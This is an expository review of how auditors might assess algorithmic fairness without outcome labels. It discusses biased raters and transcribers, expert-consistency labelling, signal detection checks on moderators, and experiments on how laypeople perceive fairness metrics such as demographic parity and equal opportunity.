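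Errors also become correlated when raters can see the algorithm's answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If an auditor showed raters the system's output, it would considerably influence the labels they gave.

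The effect is sometimes weaker. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels from annotators who first saw a proposed label with labels from annotators who did not. The proposals clearly swayed annotators on some sets of images and had little or no effect on another. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data tended only slightly to leave errors in place. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer errors in place.

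Hiding the algorithm's output from raters is easier than dealing with misleading information that both rely on. If an applicant's file omits income from informal work, the officer and the model may both underestimate the applicant, even though neither had access to the other's assessment.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, show how much can be concluded without assuming anything about this dependence. They treat some people without a recorded rearrest as "hidden recidivists" and calculate the best and worst cases for who those people might be. In their main example, they assume that rearrest records are accurate for black defendants but miss reoffending by 12% of all white defendants, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal.

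With ProPublica's rates, their formulas give a true false positive rate for white defendants of between about 4% and 29%, still well below the 45% for black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants lies between 37% and 60%, still above the 28% for black defendants. So ProPublica's finding holds under these assumptions. But the share of white defendants rated high-risk who reoffend could be anywhere from 59% to 94%, against about 63% for black defendants, so missing labels could overturn Northpointe's defence that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. The same calculation would work for raters who overlook some positives, if the auditor could set an upper bound on how many they miss.

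### A disparity made by transcribers

Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found a false gap in real data. They wanted to repeat in India an American audit of speech recognition that had found word error rates of 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. They recorded 112 high school and college students from rural and urban areas, who all spoke English as a second language, and ran the recordings through systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Freelance transcribers with previous experience supplied the reference transcripts.

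The word error rate is the number of words that the machine substitutes, omits or adds relative to the human transcript, divided by the number of words in that transcript. With the raw transcripts, all three systems seemed much worse for rural students. The disparity disappeared after the research team used the audio to revise the transcripts, first undoing grammatical corrections and paraphrases, then restoring filler words and half-finished words.

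The rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the urban transcribers corrected them despite instructions not to. Suppose a student says "I am go to market", the transcriber writes "I am going to the market", and the machine writes exactly what the student said. Compared with the transcriber's six words, the machine's perfect transcription has one substitution and one omission, so the audit records an error rate of 33%. This can happen without anyone disliking rural students, and the transcribers may well have thought they were being helpful.

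The experiment is small, and the researchers did the cleaning themselves, though they could settle any disagreement by listening to the recording again. An auditor whose loan officers disagree about a refused applicant has nothing comparable to check.

### Trusting experts where they agree

One response is to use experts' decisions as labels where the experts agree, and recorded outcomes elsewhere. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for training models this way, and an auditor could build labels by the same rule.

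Most organisations keep only one expert's decision per case, so the researchers had to infer whether experts would agree. They trained a model to predict experts' decisions from the case files. If a calibrated model gives a decision at least 95% probability, experts must largely agree on such cases, unless the same expert handled them all. The researchers therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and excluded cases where one or a few experts had most of the influence on the prediction.

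They prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate on average as the recorded outcomes if the experts are right at least as often as the records in cases where the experts agree. This condition nearly restates the hoped-for result, but stating it is useful because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can test it from the experts' decisions alone.

To test how much this condition matters, the researchers used data from a hospital emergency department and simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, but in the simulation patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority, whether or not they were later hospitalised. In one scenario, the experts judged those patients very accurately but wrongly denied priority to 72% of the younger patients without pain who would be hospitalised. A model trained only on the experts'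 decisions scored an AUC of 0.432, worse than guessing. Training on hospitalisation gave 0.796, and training on the combined labels gave 0.860. So experts who are unreliable overall can still provide useful labels, if one can identify the cases they judge well.

The researchers then made the experts biased against women:

| What the simulated experts did | AUC, recorded outcomes | AUC, expert decisions | AUC, combined labels |
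|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them turned away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turned away 80% of women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All of them turned away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method handles the second bias because 80% is below the 95% required to count as agreement, so it uses the recorded outcomes instead. But when every expert turns away every woman, the method counts their prejudice as perfect consensus, and the model learns it.

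A lender can fall back on records only if some officers have approved similar people. If none has, the method accepts the officers' judgment as the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it supplies labels where the usual statistical corrections have no data. This is reasonable when a doctor never orders a test that a patient plainly doesn't need, but it is a poor idea when lenders have traditionally excluded a group, and the data look the same in both cases.

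They suggest treating a large change in the gap between the groups' selection rates as a warning sign when expert labels are added. In the simulations, the gap moved against women by 10 points in the first scenario and 59 points in the last. But the change was 19 points in the second scenario, where the model did fine. A change could also mean that the experts had corrected a biased record, so an auditor would need other knowledge of the field to interpret it.

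The method also did well on real data from 46,544 calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, but the call workers who decide which calls to investigate also care about other dangers. Adding their consistent decisions made the model better at picking out cases where a social worker later confirmed the allegations or the family received services, with little loss in predicting removals. This is good evidence that call workers know things the removal label leaves out, but weaker evidence that their judgments are unbiased, because child welfare staff also decide whether to confirm allegations and offer services, and they could share the call workers' assumptions about families.

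### Looking for biased raters without the right answers

Asking more people doesn't remove an error they share. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses experiments in which participants classified images of white blood cells. Some participants saw many positive examples and others saw few. The share of positives affected individual judgments, and the effect could persist after the researchers pooled many people's answers. If an auditor gave raters the files from a high-repayment group in one batch and those from a low-repayment group in another, the batching alone might change the raters' standards.

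Several recent methods try to detect or correct bias from the ratings themselves. Ferrara's method uses pairwise comparisons to estimate both each item's hidden quality and each evaluator's bias for or against groups of items. It does not require specifying in advance which group might suffer, but it does rely on differences between evaluators. If most of them rank a candidate highly and one consistently marks down that candidate's group, that evaluator's bias can be detected. But if all of them marked the group down by the same amount, their comparisons would look the same as if the group's members were slightly worse.

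*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies a technique called confident learning to medical and other images in which annotators have outlined an object. It trains a model on part of the labels, finds places in the remaining images where the model's confident predictions differ from the annotator's outline, and compares how often this happens in each group. It also records whether annotators tended to outline too much or too little. The paper describes the results as proxies, since a difference may be the model's error rather than the annotator's. A model trained on labels that are all biased the same way may also reproduce that bias, in which case the method would miss it.

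*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) combines annotators' labels so that each group receives positive labels at nearly the same rate. This would remove the effect of a prejudice that lowered one group's rate. It would also remove a real difference between groups, so an auditor using it on the lender's groups A and B would have to replace some accurate labels with wrong ones.

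### Checking raters against better judgments

An auditor who has a small set of more trustworthy labels can use them to estimate the bias of individual decision-makers. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) does this by relying on the fact that models pick up the biases of the people who label their training data. The method trains a separate model to imitate each decision-maker. It then adjusts each model's thresholds so that the ratio of the model's positive decisions to the person's is the same in every group, which is meant to cancel any bias introduced by the training itself. Finally, it runs the models on the trusted cases and compares their true positive rates between groups.

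The decision-maker never has to see the trusted cases, which helps when the decisions are years old. The guarantee holds only if the imitation has the right mathematical form, and a physician who reacted to something missing from the file would be hard to imitate. Dong and colleagues take their trusted labels from panels of experts who have more time and better procedures. They reject averaging the judgments of the people under scrutiny, because those people may all hold the same stereotype.

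Facebook has used a different check on the reviewers who decide whether posts break its rules on bullying. An expert in the policy labels some of the same posts, and the company treats the expert's answers as correct (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021, *Fairness On The Ground*). Comparing reviewers' error rates across groups of users can still mislead, because most posts are easy to judge, such as "Happy birthday!" A group that posts more of these can have a lower false positive rate even if reviewers are harsher on its borderline posts.

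The company instead uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain decisions. The theory assumes that each post gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, and that the reviewer removes it if the evidence exceeds a threshold t. Evidence from acceptable posts follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and evidence from violating posts follows one with mean d′ and the same spread. A large d′ means that reviewers can easily tell the two apart. Both quantities follow from the reviewers' false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

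t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

If φ is the share of posts that break the rules, the reviewers are behaving as though missing a violation were c times as bad as removing an acceptable post:

c = (1 − φ)/φ × exp(−t·d′ + d′²/2)

Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of acceptable posts and miss 20% of violations in each of two groups. Then t is 1.28 and d′ is 2.12 for both groups. If 20% of the first group's posts break the rules, c is about 2.5, and reviewers remove a post once it seems 29% likely to be a violation. If 10% of the second group's posts break the rules, c is about 5.6, and the threshold for removal falls to 15%. Reviewers are therefore holding the second group to a much stricter standard, even though the error rates are the same.

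This depends on the model being roughly right. Bakalar and colleagues note that it goes wrong if posts fall into three clusters, such as clearly fine, clearly abusive and ambiguous. A low d′ for one group might mean that its posts are hard to judge or that reviewers aren't careful enough with them. And if the expert shares the reviewers' bias, the check won't detect it. That is less worrying in content moderation than in lending, because the company wrote the policy and can decide what breaks it, whereas a senior loan officer can't decide whether someone would have repaid.

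### Experts who made the decisions

A good loan officer should recognise more of the creditworthy applicants than a stranger would, and mistake fewer of the others for creditworthy, which makes s higher and f lower. But expertise doesn't ensure that s and f are the same for every group. Dong and colleagues cite research that found racial and gender disparities in physicians' assessments of heart patients, and research that found supervisors gave black employees lower performance ratings. Lay raters have prejudices too, so these findings are a reason to test experts rather than replace them with the public.

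Experts may satisfy the independence assumption less well than outsiders. A lender would naturally ask its own loan officers to label refused applicants, but those officers may have refused the applicants themselves or made the decisions from which the model learned. Officers reviewing a model trained on their own decisions would tend to find its refusals sensible. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about companies that evaluate language models with the same annotators who produce training data, because models may score well by matching those annotators' preferences.

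Their experience also has the same gap as the lender's records. An officer learns to judge borrowers by seeing who repays, but never sees whether the kind of applicant the lender always turns down would have repaid. After thirty years in the job, the officer may be very good at judging people like those who got loans, and more confident about the rest without knowing any more about them. An officer from a lender that did approve such applicants would be a better choice, having seen some of them repay.

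## Which disparities do people call unfair when they can see the true outcomes?

Nobody can check a direct fairness rating against repayment records, but researchers can find out what raters respond to by inventing cases with known outcomes. They show people what an algorithm predicted and what happened, then see which fairness metric the answers resemble. If people object mainly when the algorithm turns down creditworthy applicants, their ratings might still reflect some of those wrongful rejections when the outcomes are missing. If people ignore the outcomes they are shown, it is hard to see how their ratings could substitute for outcome data.

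### Ten people and two algorithms

Fairness metrics conflict with one another. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) argue that the right metric for a given setting is the one that best matches people's idea of fairness there, because algorithmic decisions affect people's lives. This is a strong claim, since a survey can show what people think is fair but not whether they are right, but the results matter to an auditor whether or not the claim holds.

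Each participant saw a series of screens, each showing ten invented people, with colours for race and gender. The screen gave each person's true outcome and the predictions of two algorithms, which always had the same overall accuracy. The participant chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory and typed a reason. For 100 participants the algorithms predicted reoffending, and for another 100 they predicted skin cancer.

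The researchers considered four metrics that might explain a participant's choices: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. Equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal opportunity, because the false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate.

To turn choices into evidence, they first measured how unequal an algorithm is by a given metric. If b is a group's rate on that metric, μ the average rate and N the number of groups, the inequality is

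I = 1/(2N) × the sum over groups of [(b/μ)² − 1]

This is zero when all groups have the same rate. The researchers then assumed that someone who cares about the metric usually, but not always, picks the more unequal algorithm:

P(picks algorithm 1) = e^I₁ / (e^I₁ + e^I₂)

Suppose algorithm 1 predicts reoffending in only one of two groups, while algorithm 2 predicts it equally often in both. Under demographic parity, I₁ is 0.5 and I₂ is zero, so a participant who judges fairness by that metric picks algorithm 1 about 62% of the time. If the other three metrics show no difference between the algorithms, participants who use them pick at random. Each of the four metrics starts with a 25% probability of being the one a participant uses, and if the participant picks algorithm 1, the probability for demographic parity rises to about 29%.

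One answer therefore gives little information about a participant's metric, and in simulations with randomly chosen screens, identifying the metric took at least 600 screens. The researchers instead had software choose the most informative screen each time from 9,262 possibilities, which cut the number needed to about 20. They counted a participant as matching a metric if that metric's final probability was above 80%. In an additional experiment with 50 participants, they removed demographic parity from the list and added two other metrics.

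| Metric matched | Crime | Cancer | Crime, revised list | Cancer, revised list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | not offered | not offered |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Equal false positive rates | not offered | not offered | 32% | 18% |
| Equal shares of wrong negative predictions | not offered | not offered | 0% | 0% |
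| None | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

The researchers had preregistered predictions that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario, but both predictions were wrong.

Most participants' choices matched demographic parity, which ignores true outcomes, even though participants could see those outcomes. A typical explanation was "It expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't mention whether they did.

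This is discouraging for an auditor who is missing outcome data, because if raters judge by approval rates, their ratings give the auditor no new information. Such raters would even object to the improved lender described earlier, which approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, because its overall approval rates are 60% for one group and 40% for the other.

### Did participants reject the outcomes or just not use them?

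Perhaps participants cared about errors but found them too hard to count. Ten people divided by race and gender make very small groups, and the false negative rate uses only the members who reoffended. If only one did, the rate is either 0% or 100%. Counting positive predictions is much easier.

To check whether difficult arithmetic explained the results, Srivastava and colleagues ran a smaller version in which the screen displayed the disparities on all four metrics. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, so arithmetic probably doesn't explain the result there. In the cancer scenario it matched 9 of 20, which the paper calls a majority even though it is less than half. With only 20 people, the true share in the cancer scenario could plausibly be from a quarter to two-thirds, so the effort of counting may partly explain that result.

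A bigger problem is that the main experiment did not include equal false positive rates in its list of metrics, even though ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often. An algorithm that flags more people in one group will often wrongly flag more of them too. Someone upset about false positives could therefore make many of the same choices as someone who wants demographic parity, and the software was not set up to pick screens that would distinguish the two.

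When the researchers included equal false positive rates among the candidate metrics, it was the most common match in the crime scenario. They see the revised experiment as support for their original finding, since about half the participants no longer matched any metric. But the other half matched a metric that uses outcomes, under the same 80% threshold. A match shows only that a metric fits someone's choices better than the others on the list, not that the person believes in it. The experiment is still good evidence that people notice unequal predictions, but it doesn't establish that four in five of them don't care who actually reoffended.

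Participants also never had to give up accuracy to get parity, because the two algorithms on each screen were equally accurate. In a separate survey, the same researchers offered three algorithms: one was 94% accurate overall but ten points more accurate for men than for women, one was 86% accurate for both, and one fell in between. More people favoured accuracy for deciding jail time than for setting bail, and for detecting skin cancer than for predicting the severity of flu. The decisions would not affect any of the participants, and the researchers acknowledge that a personal stake might have changed the answers. One participant wrote afterwards that the question "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" must come up.

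### When the groups themselves differ

Unequal error rates are hard to judge because fair treatment can produce them. Suppose group A has 80 strong loan applicants and 20 weak ones, and group B has 20 strong and 80 weak. In both groups, 90% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones would repay. A lender that approves every strong applicant and no weak ones treats identical applicants the same way, yet its true positive rate is 92% in A and 43% in B, and its decisions are correct for 86% of A and 74% of B.

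Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether the lender holds one group to a higher standard, an auditor would compare applicants at the margin, whom it only just approved or only just refused. Error rates also count people whose cases were never close, like the easy posts that Facebook's reviewers see. (Why group B has fewer strong applicants is a separate question, and the answer may well be an unfair one.)

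*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people make allowances for such differences. Participants read about a hospital using AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

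Participants preferred an equally accurate final system when the separate models were equally accurate, and also when they had no information about the separate models. But when the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the unequal system got the highest average fairness rating. Its lead was statistically significant over the 83% type of system but less certain over the 88% type.

The unequal system did surprisingly well against the one that was 88% accurate for everyone, even though the equal system would have helped Race B without making Race A worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged the final system by how far it departed from the separate models. Some participants may also have doubted that 88% for both was achievable, though the question presented it as a fact.

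The amount of training data affected these judgments. When the race with the less accurate model had more data, participants generally rated the unequal system significantly higher than the others. When the race with the more accurate model had more data, the unequal system still had the highest average rating, but its lead was no longer significant. This makes sense because the hospital could fix a shortage of data, whereas worse accuracy despite more data suggests that the task is harder.

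These results contradict those of Srivastava and colleagues less directly than they seem to. In the earlier experiment, the algorithms on each screen were equally accurate, so participants couldn't object to unequal overall accuracy. Participants here couldn't ask for demographic parity because they weren't told how often each system predicted cancer. But the later experiment shows that people can use information about true outcomes when someone with outcome labels has already summarized it as one percentage per group. With no information about the groups, participants defaulted to equality.

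Of the 380 people who started the survey, 85 finished it and passed the quality checks. The researchers recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7. People with this background would know that some prediction tasks are harder than others, but many people affected by a machine learning system would not.

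The labels "Race A" and "Race B" kept participants from applying stereotypes about real groups, but also from considering those groups' history. Someone told that a system worked worse for black patients might think of unequal medical care before thinking that the task was harder. Participants also didn't see base rates, which the researchers worried would be confusing because a model that always predicts "no cancer" can be very accurate in a group where cancer is rare. Since participants never learned what caused the differences, the paper's conclusion that people accept "legitimate" differences is a little too strong.

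### Loans, scholarships and bail

In some settings, people readily reject equal treatment of unequal cases. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, told 200 people about two applicants who each wanted a $50,000 loan from an officer with only $50,000 to lend. Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates and rated the fairness of three decisions: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and dividing it in proportion to the rates. At rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split would be about $31,800 and $18,200.

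Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for every pair, even when the repayment rates were 55% and 50%. They also preferred it to giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but showed no clear preference when the rates were further apart. In a second study, which told 1,800 people the applicants' race, participants again preferred the proportional split overall, although the stronger applicant's race affected some of the other comparisons.

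These raters were clearly using information about repayment. But the proportional split was also the compromise between the other two options, which may explain some of its appeal. In practice, a bank can't usually give a risky borrower 36% of a mortgage, and a real auditor wouldn't have a repayment rate for everyone, as the raters did.

In a ranking experiment, people's fairness ratings departed even more clearly from demographic parity. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, had 480 people rate how fairly a committee had ranked eight students for scholarships, from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for last. Participants saw each student's grade and group. The groups were black and white for some participants, and "yellow" and "purple" for others.

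The researchers used two metrics that extend demographic parity to rankings. NDKL measures whether each group has a proportional share of the top place, the top two, the top three and so on, giving more weight to places near the top. ARP compares every student with every member of the other group and measures whether one group ranks higher in more of these pairs.

In one scenario, all four students in one group had better grades than all four in the other. Ranking by grade gave the first group $26,000 and the second $10,000, which was completely unfair by both metrics. Participants tended to rate it as fair, whether the groups had racial or colour labels. They generally preferred rankings that were fair by NDKL to those that were fair by ARP, but Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the NDKL rankings being closer to grade order. Support for ranking by grade was not universal,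 since some participants wrote that grades reflect unequal circumstances and that the committee could reasonably adjust for this.

People may think about bail differently from scholarships, which are supposed to reward merit. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people to compare two models for deciding whether defendants get bail. Each model was equal between black and white defendants on one measure and unequal on another. For example, one model wrongly denied bail to 35% of defendants in both groups but was more accurate for one race. The other model was 61% accurate for both groups but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one race and 24% of the other. Participants saw the percentages in bar charts, so they didn't have to calculate anything.

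Participants who chose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy preferred equal false positive rates, by 54% to 15% when the inequalities disadvantaged white defendants and by 57% to 18% when they disadvantaged black defendants. When the choice was between equal false positive rates and equal rates of bail (demographic parity), 47% preferred equal false positive rates and 16% preferred equal rates of bail if white defendants were at a disadvantage. Participants had no significant preference if black defendants were at a disadvantage.

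Harrison and colleagues note that this differs from the earlier finding in favour of demographic parity. Of the 24 models they tested, only one had ratings that leaned significantly towards "biased". That model granted bail at equal rates but wrongly denied it to more black defendants.

The wording of the question also matters. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, not which was less fair, and the bail experiment suggests that people distinguish between the two. In that experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as not at all or only somewhat biased and also as not at all or only somewhat fair. In some cases they objected to a false positive rate that was equal across races but high.

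### Do people understand the metrics?

These experiments assume that people understand what they are comparing. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested this by presenting metrics as rules for a hiring manager. For demographic parity, the rule required women to make up the same fraction of job offers as of applicants. Participants then answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

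A first study tested 147 people's understanding of demographic parity, or a close equivalent, applied to awards and art prizes. Their average score was 6.2 out of 9. A second study of 349 people compared four rules, and the average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that didn't measure understanding consistently. Seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers, so guessing could earn more than 40%. Participants' confidence in their understanding of the rule was unrelated to their scores.

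The hardest rule was equal opportunity, which concerns false negatives, in this case qualified people who don't get an offer. Scores were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity, and several participants said they didn't see why a manager would turn down a qualified candidate. Equal opportunity is also the metric the lender's auditor would most like raters to keep in mind. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school.

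Participants who understood a rule less well were less likely to object to it. In the first study, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The relationship was much weaker in the second study, with a correlation of about 0.11. Still, an auditor should check that people can say what a metric does before treating their approval of it as informed consent.

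Poor understanding may help explain why demographic parity matches people's choices well when they have to work from raw predictions and badly when bar charts show them the disparities. This is a guess, because Saha and colleagues didn't test people's choices between algorithms. It also can't be the whole explanation, since the choices of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario matched demographic parity even when they could see the disparities.

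### Is there one lay standard?

People may judge fairness by a standard that sensibly depends on the situation, such as equalizing whichever error does the most harm. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested this idea with 213 people and three settings that get little public discussion. The models predicted which patients would need intensive care, recognised medical staff by their faces, or detected fraudulent rent payments.

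Participants understood that different mistakes were more dangerous in different settings, but overall their preferences between metrics didn't change significantly across settings and showed little relation to the risks they perceived. With about 70 people per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result weakens the case that an auditor could use the stakes to predict which metric the public prefers.

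How researchers ask the question seems to matter at least as much. In an experiment by Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), 109 science and engineering students in Zurich read about an employment agency that used predictions to decide which job seekers would get coaching. They saw full tables of correct and incorrect predictions for black and white job seekers and passed a comprehension check. They then chose one of four metrics, calculated the gap between the two groups themselves, and rated the fairness of the agency's decisions from 1 to 7.

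Demographic parity was not the most popular choice. Half of the students first had to consider who benefits from coaching and who deserves it, which made them more likely to choose the share of all job seekers who received coaching and found work as the measure of fairness. Kandul and colleagues also cite a hiring experiment by Sengewald and others in which people thought systems designed for equal opportunity or equalized odds were fairer than one designed for demographic parity.

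The ratings are more revealing than the choices. Every student was rating the same decisions:

| Metric the student chose | Gap between white and black job seekers | Average fairness rating | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 5 points | 4.2 | 25 |
| Equal opportunity | 9 points | 3.4 | 48 |
| Demographic parity | 21 points | 3.0 | 22 |
| Share coached who found work | 23 points | 2.5 | 14 |

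The decisions seemed less fair to students who had just calculated a larger gap. Part of this may be because the students chose their own metrics, and those already unhappy with the agency may have picked one that showed a large gap. Each metric also had only one gap, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the gap's size from the effect of the metric. But the pattern fits the other experiments, where people objected to whichever inequality the researchers had made easiest to see, unless a grade or repayment rate seemed to justify it.

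People dislike unexplained gaps between groups, but which gap they dislike depends on what they can see. This evidence therefore shows no single, stable lay standard that an auditor could use in place of a formula. An auditor without outcome labels can show people only the gap in approval rates.

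## Do fairness ratings fall when an algorithm is biased?

An auditor who replaces a fairness metric with ratings assumes that the ratings fall when the metric would have shown a disparity. Researchers can test this by showing some people a biased algorithm and others an unbiased one, then comparing their ratings. Some experiments give participants a table of each group's error rates, while others show individual cases and leave participants to notice the pattern. An auditor without outcome labels can't make the table, so raters in a real audit would have to notice the pattern too. They would also have less information, since these experiments often reveal what happened to each person.

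### What good tracking would look like

Useful ratings would rank fairer systems higher. If one lender approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups and another approves 90% in one group and 70% in the other, the second should get a lower average rating. This ranking should hold even if irrelevant factors change, such as whether the raters got loans themselves. Fairness perceptions are appropriate if they rise when a system is fair by a stated standard and fall when it is not.

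Raters would also have to detect disparities of realistic size, which are hard to see in a handful of cases. Suppose a lender's true positive rates are 90% for one group and 70% for another, and a rater sees ten creditworthy applicants from each group, knowing that all of them would repay. The disadvantaged group will have more wrongful refusals in about 81% of such samples. In the rest, the two groups will have equal numbers or the advantaged group will have more, so even a rater who reads every file perfectly will sometimes see no problem.

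*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that people perceive disparities according to something like Weber's law, under which the same difference is harder to notice between larger quantities. If so, the lender's gap would look bigger when stated as refusal rates of 10% and 30% than as approval rates of 90% and 70%.

Finally, raters have to be able to detect bias without being told about it. An auditor who can show them a table of true positive rates has already found the disparity. Without outcome data, raters can only guess whether an algorithm is biased unless the bias shows in the files, for example if a lender refuses women whose finances match those of men it approves.

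### When researchers describe the bias

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited 590 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. They told participants that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Some participants saw a table in which the algorithm's error rate was between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. Others saw error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and large gaps by race and age. Participants had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before continuing.

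They then entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their work history, and were told whether they had passed. The result was random, which the researchers explained afterwards. Participants rated the process on six statements, including "the process described is fair", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

A description of strong group bias (unequal error rates) lowered the average rating by 0.40 points, and failing lowered it by 1.03. Outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision was good for the person doing the rating, therefore mattered about two and a half times as much. Even participants who had said beforehand that they expected to fail gave significantly lower ratings when they did, and their ratings were the lowest of all. The effect of failing therefore wasn't just due to people thinking the algorithm had misjudged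 them.

People rated the biased algorithm as less fair when they could see the error rates. Bias lowered the ratings by about a quarter of their standard deviation, which was 1.5 points. With 20 raters for each algorithm, and the same mix of passes and failures, the biased algorithm would get the lower average rating about 80% of the time.

However, the effect depended on who had built the algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' regression, unequal error rates lowered ratings by about a point when an outside company had built it, and by almost nothing when the organisation's own computer scientists had, either alone or with other staff. They suggest that participants may have assumed an internal team had good reasons for the unequal errors. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a disparity could barely lower a lender's fairness ratings if the lender had built the software itself.

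The experiment tested only one set of unequal error rates, so it can't show whether ratings fall further as a disparity grows. The table didn't distinguish between failing a good worker and passing a bad one, so participants couldn't be sure whom the bias hurt. Some of the six statements were about the quality of the decisions, such as whether the process would make mistakes, so the average measures more than fairness.

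Describing a disparity doesn't always lower ratings. In the cancer experiment by Tong and colleagues, participants sometimes rated the system with unequal accuracy as the fairest. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), researchers told some participants that hiring decisions are unjust to marginalised groups. This lowered their fairness ratings for hiring procedures by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but not their ratings of hiring's results, its treatment of people or its overall fairness. On average, participants already thought hiring was unfair, so they may not have learned anything new from the message.

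The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) reports that simply telling people about potential AI bias reduces their blind trust in AI's fairness. That may be healthy, but a warning about AI in general applies equally to fair and unfair lenders, so it could lower the ratings of both without helping an auditor tell them apart.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), job seekers and human resources staff used a tool for assessing fairness. The researchers conclude that a non-technical user can identify the worst-treated group without understanding why the system treats it worse or what the metrics measure. How well participants thought they understood the tool correlated only weakly (0.26) with how well they performed.

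### How outcome favourability distorts a survey

The easiest people for a lender to survey are its own borrowers, and it approved every one of them. The regression by Wang and colleagues gives the average ratings to expect from people who passed and people who failed:

| | Raters who passed | Raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Unequal error rates | 4.4 | 3.3 |

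Suppose loan applicants react as these workers did. If the lender in the earlier example surveyed only the 94 of 200 applicants it approved, its average fairness rating would be 4.4. A lender with equal error rates and the same approval rate would average only 4.2 if it surveyed all its applicants, so the biased lender would look fairer. This is the selective labels problem again, because the survey leaves out the creditworthy people whom the lender wrongly refused.

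Surveying everyone doesn't fully solve this, because the average rating then depends on how many people the lender approves. If a biased lender approved 38 more of every 100 applicants, its average rating would rise by as much as the bias lowers it.

Comparing the two groups' average ratings doesn't work either. With approval rates of 60% in group A and 34% in group B, outcome favourability alone would make group B's average about 0.27 points lower. Group B's average would still be 0.21 points lower for the improved lender described earlier, which has equal true positive rates but approval rates of 60% and 40%. The auditor would be measuring the gap in approval rates, which could be calculated more precisely from the lender's files.

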